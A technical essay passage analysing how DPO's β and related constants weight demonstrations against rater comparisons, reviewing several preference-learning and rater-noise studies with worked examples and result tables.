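The earlier two-option example, with 9 of 10 demonstrations and 60 of 100 comparisons favouring A, shows when DPO's β can be read as a ratio. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers to a prompt, and the original model gives each half the time. The table shows the share of A answers after training. Fine-tuning on the demonstrations alone would make this share 90%.

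| DPO's β | Comparisons only | Both sources in one objective | Fine-tuning first, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 62.7% | 93.1% |
| 0.18 | 90% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 93.4% | 99.8% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 90.9% | almost 100% |

With comparisons only, every β fits the data perfectly. With a smaller β, the model has to move further from the reference to predict that 60% of raters prefer A. Comparisons alone therefore can't determine β, which in this use specifies how the model should behave.

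Once one objective combines demonstrations and comparisons, the chosen value of β can be right or wrong. The two sources imply the same model at β = 0.18, which is 1 divided by the ratio of 5.42 found earlier. At β = 0.01, fitting the comparisons alone would produce a far more extreme model, but they have so little influence on the combined objective that the result stays close to the demonstrators' 90%.

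The last column is ordinary practice. Rafailov and colleagues use the fine-tuned model as the reference whenever they have it, and otherwise fit a reference to the preferred answers in the comparisons. A reference that has already learned from the demonstrations contains the factor exp(β_D · r), and DPO then multiplies it by exp((β_C/β) · r). The final model follows the reward with a coefficient of

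β_D + β_C/β.

At β = 0.18, each source on its own supports a 90% probability of the better answer, but training on one after the other gives 98.8%. No value of β makes this procedure equivalent to the joint likelihood, because the second stage applies the raters' preferences as a change from the demonstrators' behaviour, even when both groups follow the same reward. Designers may welcome the result, since they often want a model that writes the better answer more reliably than people do. But β then describes the model's behaviour rather than the relative noise of writers and raters.

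Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this result in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*. The three-stage recipe ends with a model that follows the sum of two separately learned rewards, so it carries over the errors of both. In one of their examples, two answers are equally good, 100 demonstrations are split evenly between them, and 6 of 10 comparisons favour the first. The three-stage recipe produces the first answer 60% of the time, matching the comparisons and ignoring the demonstrations. The joint fit produces it 51% of the time.

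The influence of the demonstrations in the staged recipe also depends on how far fine-tuning moves the model before DPO starts. Wang and colleagues point out that the reference model drops out of the fine-tuning objective as a constant, so nothing holds the model near its starting point. They therefore lower the learning rate for fine-tuning, which raised the final model's win rate by up to six percentage points. The learning rate can thus act as another weight on the demonstrations, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

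### One joint objective and its constants

Li and colleagues propose learning the reward and the language model together from both sources. Their main method alternates between training the model on the current reward and updating the reward to fit demonstrations and comparisons. A simpler version, Direct AIHF, skips the separate reward and maximises

w₁ × (average log π of the demonstrations) + (average log σ(β · [ℓ(y₁) − ℓ(y₂)]) of the comparisons).

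| Constant | Where it appears | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | In front of the demonstration term | A loss weight, λ |
| β | Penalty for leaving the starting model, in the main method | 1/β_D |
| 1 (not written) | In front of the reward gap in comparisons, in the main method | β_C |
| β | Inside the sigmoid in Direct AIHF | β_C/β_D |

The paper is inconsistent about β_C. It derives the comparison formula by treating a rater as a writer with only two options, which would make β_C and β_D both equal to 1/β. The next line drops the 1/β, leaving β_C at 1. When β is 0.1, this changes β_C/β_D from 1 to 0.1. The printed gradient of the demonstration term also lacks a factor of 1/β, so unless β is 1, the w₁ in the algorithm is not quite the same as the w₁ in the objective.

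Li and colleagues say that w₁ reflects the relative size of the two datasets. Their larger experiment had 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons. Because the objective averages within each dataset, w₁ would have to be about 3.4 to restore the plain joint likelihood. They tried much smaller values in Direct AIHF.

| w₁ | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63.46% |
| 0.001 | 63.80% |
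| 0.0001 | 64.28% |
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 63.19% |

The best value is about 34,000 times smaller than the likelihood implies. Oddly, this weight adds a full point over DPO, while one a hundred times larger adds only a quarter of a point. Chance or some other difference between the training runs seems a more likely explanation than the demonstrations. The test also varied only w₁, so it can't be used to determine the right β.

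In a smaller experiment with a billion-parameter model, the main method did better than the three-stage recipe. With 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, it earned an average reward of 1.17 from an outside reward model, against 0.71 for the three-stage recipe. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90. These results are reasonable evidence for learning jointly, but they provide little evidence about human writers, because a language model wrote the "demonstrations", which were the preferred answers from a comparison dataset. The starting models had also already trained on those answers, so the reference was not independent of the demonstrations.

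### How researchers model rater noise

Most recent work on coefficients for language models concerns the raters. A common approach gives each rater one coefficient. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, criticises this approach for keeping the coefficient fixed across all contexts. Someone who judges recipes well may judge legal arguments badly.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) come closest to measuring β_C on real language data in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They built 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries scored answers from several language models. They then fitted one reward for everyone together with a coefficient that depends on the rater's characteristics. To separate the coefficient from the size of the reward, they fixed the effect of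 one characteristic at 1, so the other effects are relative to it and none is an absolute β_C.

| Rater characteristic | Estimated effect on the coefficient |
|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | +0.283 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | +0.203 |
| Lives in the US | +0.158 |
| Male | +0.053 |
| Fluent in English | +0.009 |
| Unsure whether they have used a language model directly | −0.079 |

The reported confidence intervals look too narrow. The interval for ages 55–64 is 0.277 to 0.289, which implies a standard error of about 0.003. If everyone shared a coefficient of 1, even 42,306 independent comparisons with ideal reward gaps would give a standard error of about 0.007. The actual comparisons are also not independent, since each person supplied about 28 on average, often from the same set of scores.

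Fitting a single reward also makes disagreement among raters look like noise, as in the car study. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, and no rater ever makes a mistake. Then two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Dong and colleagues use this pattern to show that no single reward can fit pooled preferences that form a cycle. The best-fitting reward here scores all three answers equally, so the raters appear to choose at random even though each one's β_C is infinite.

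*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses several people's answers to the same comparison. It alternates between inferring the true preference and estimating each person's reliability, including habits such as declaring a tie too often. Because it then weights the training examples by reliability, its constants are closer to loss weights than to rationality coefficients. Like the agreement methods described earlier, it risks treating a minority with different values as unreliable.

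Imai and colleagues treat DPO's β as a random draw for each comparison instead of fixing it. Their method, MixDPO, averages the choice probability over a distribution of β and learns that distribution along with the model. This applies the mixed logit from the car study to a single coefficient instead of to many tastes. They tried lognormal and gamma distributions, both starting with a mean of about 0.1. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the answers of a 2.8-billion-parameter model to those of the fine-tuned model it started from.

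| Training data | Fixed β of 0.1 | Lognormal β | Gamma β |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Community Alignment | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Anthropic HH | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |

Imai and colleagues chose the first two datasets for their varied raters and prompts, and both the gamma and lognormal distributions helped on them. The abstract reports the 11.2-point gain on PRISM. But the gamma version lost 11 points on Anthropic HH with one model and almost 17 with another, so the lognormal version looks safer.

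They also suggest that the learned variance of β measures how much preferences vary in strength within a dataset. The variance was lowest on Anthropic HH, whose raters are more alike, but the mean of β was lower there too. Halving every β and doubling every log-ratio leaves the predictions unchanged and cuts the variance to a quarter, so some of the difference may only reflect scale. The standard deviation divided by the mean would be a better measure.

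### Lowering β where bias is likely

The per-comparison coefficients in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* depend on a judge model's estimate D of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on a first diagnosis. Each coefficient is

β = σ(k · (θ − D)).

In the main experiment, k is 30 and θ is 0.40. A comparison with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. The formula is smooth, but its slope is so steep that it gives almost no weight to any comparison the judge rates as suspicious.

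The researchers took test questions with a known better answer and a typical biased answer. Without using human raters, they generated three comparisons favouring the biased answer for each one favouring the better answer. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and then trained a language model on that reward. On the larger dataset, CogBias, with 2,900 test questions, the resulting model gave the better answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the original model and about 1.7% for models trained with a fixed β. On a second dataset with only 21 test questions, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for fixed values.

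The fixed values could hardly have done better, because a constant β only rescales the reward. Whether β is 0.1 or 1, the answer favored by the three-to-one majority scores higher. For the better answer to score higher, the average β of the biased comparisons must be less than a third of the β of the correct one. With five biased comparisons for each correct one, the average must be less than a fifth of that β, and the method's score fell to 53.5%.

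The same reasoning explains why the paper's score on the small dataset was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β, when β depended on whether the question invited bias but not on which answer the person chose. Lowering β for everyone who answers a question reduces the weight of the careful minority's answers as much as the biased majority's.

The method's success therefore depends on the judge's accuracy. The share of better answers rose by over 80 points for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by a point at most for the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time. The paper also reports that the method tolerates a noisier judge, but that test only involved recalculating the coefficients, without retraining the model.

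In effect, the judge supplies the information about which answers are better, and the coefficient applies it. Relying on the judge is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the paper acknowledges a risk of paternalism. The assumption is easy to accept for errors in probability, where there is a right answer, but it would be harder to defend if the judge labelled a minority's political or religious preferences as bias.

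### The missing estimate

No study appears to have estimated both β_D and β_C from human language data. Liu and colleagues use data from real raters but no written answers. Li and colleagues combine demonstrations and comparisons but set the constants by hand. The rater studies described here used models with at most eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

In principle, researchers could estimate the ratio with existing tools. They would need people's written answers and comparisons for the same prompts, and a reference model that had learned from neither. They could then fit β together with the model in the joint objective, choosing the value that makes all the data most probable. In the two-answer example that value is 0.18, but the 95% interval calculated earlier for β_D/β_C corresponds to a range for β of about 0.004 to 0.9. A useful estimate would require far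 more data.

A dataset may have only one human-written answer for each prompt, so the model has to learn what writers favour by generalising across prompts. People's answers also differ from a language model's in ways unrelated to quality, such as typing errors and shorter sentences. The demonstration formula treats every such difference as something the writers value. If raters don't care about typing errors, no single ratio will fit both the demonstrations and the comparisons, and researchers would need to run the econometricians' test of shared tastes before interpreting the estimate.
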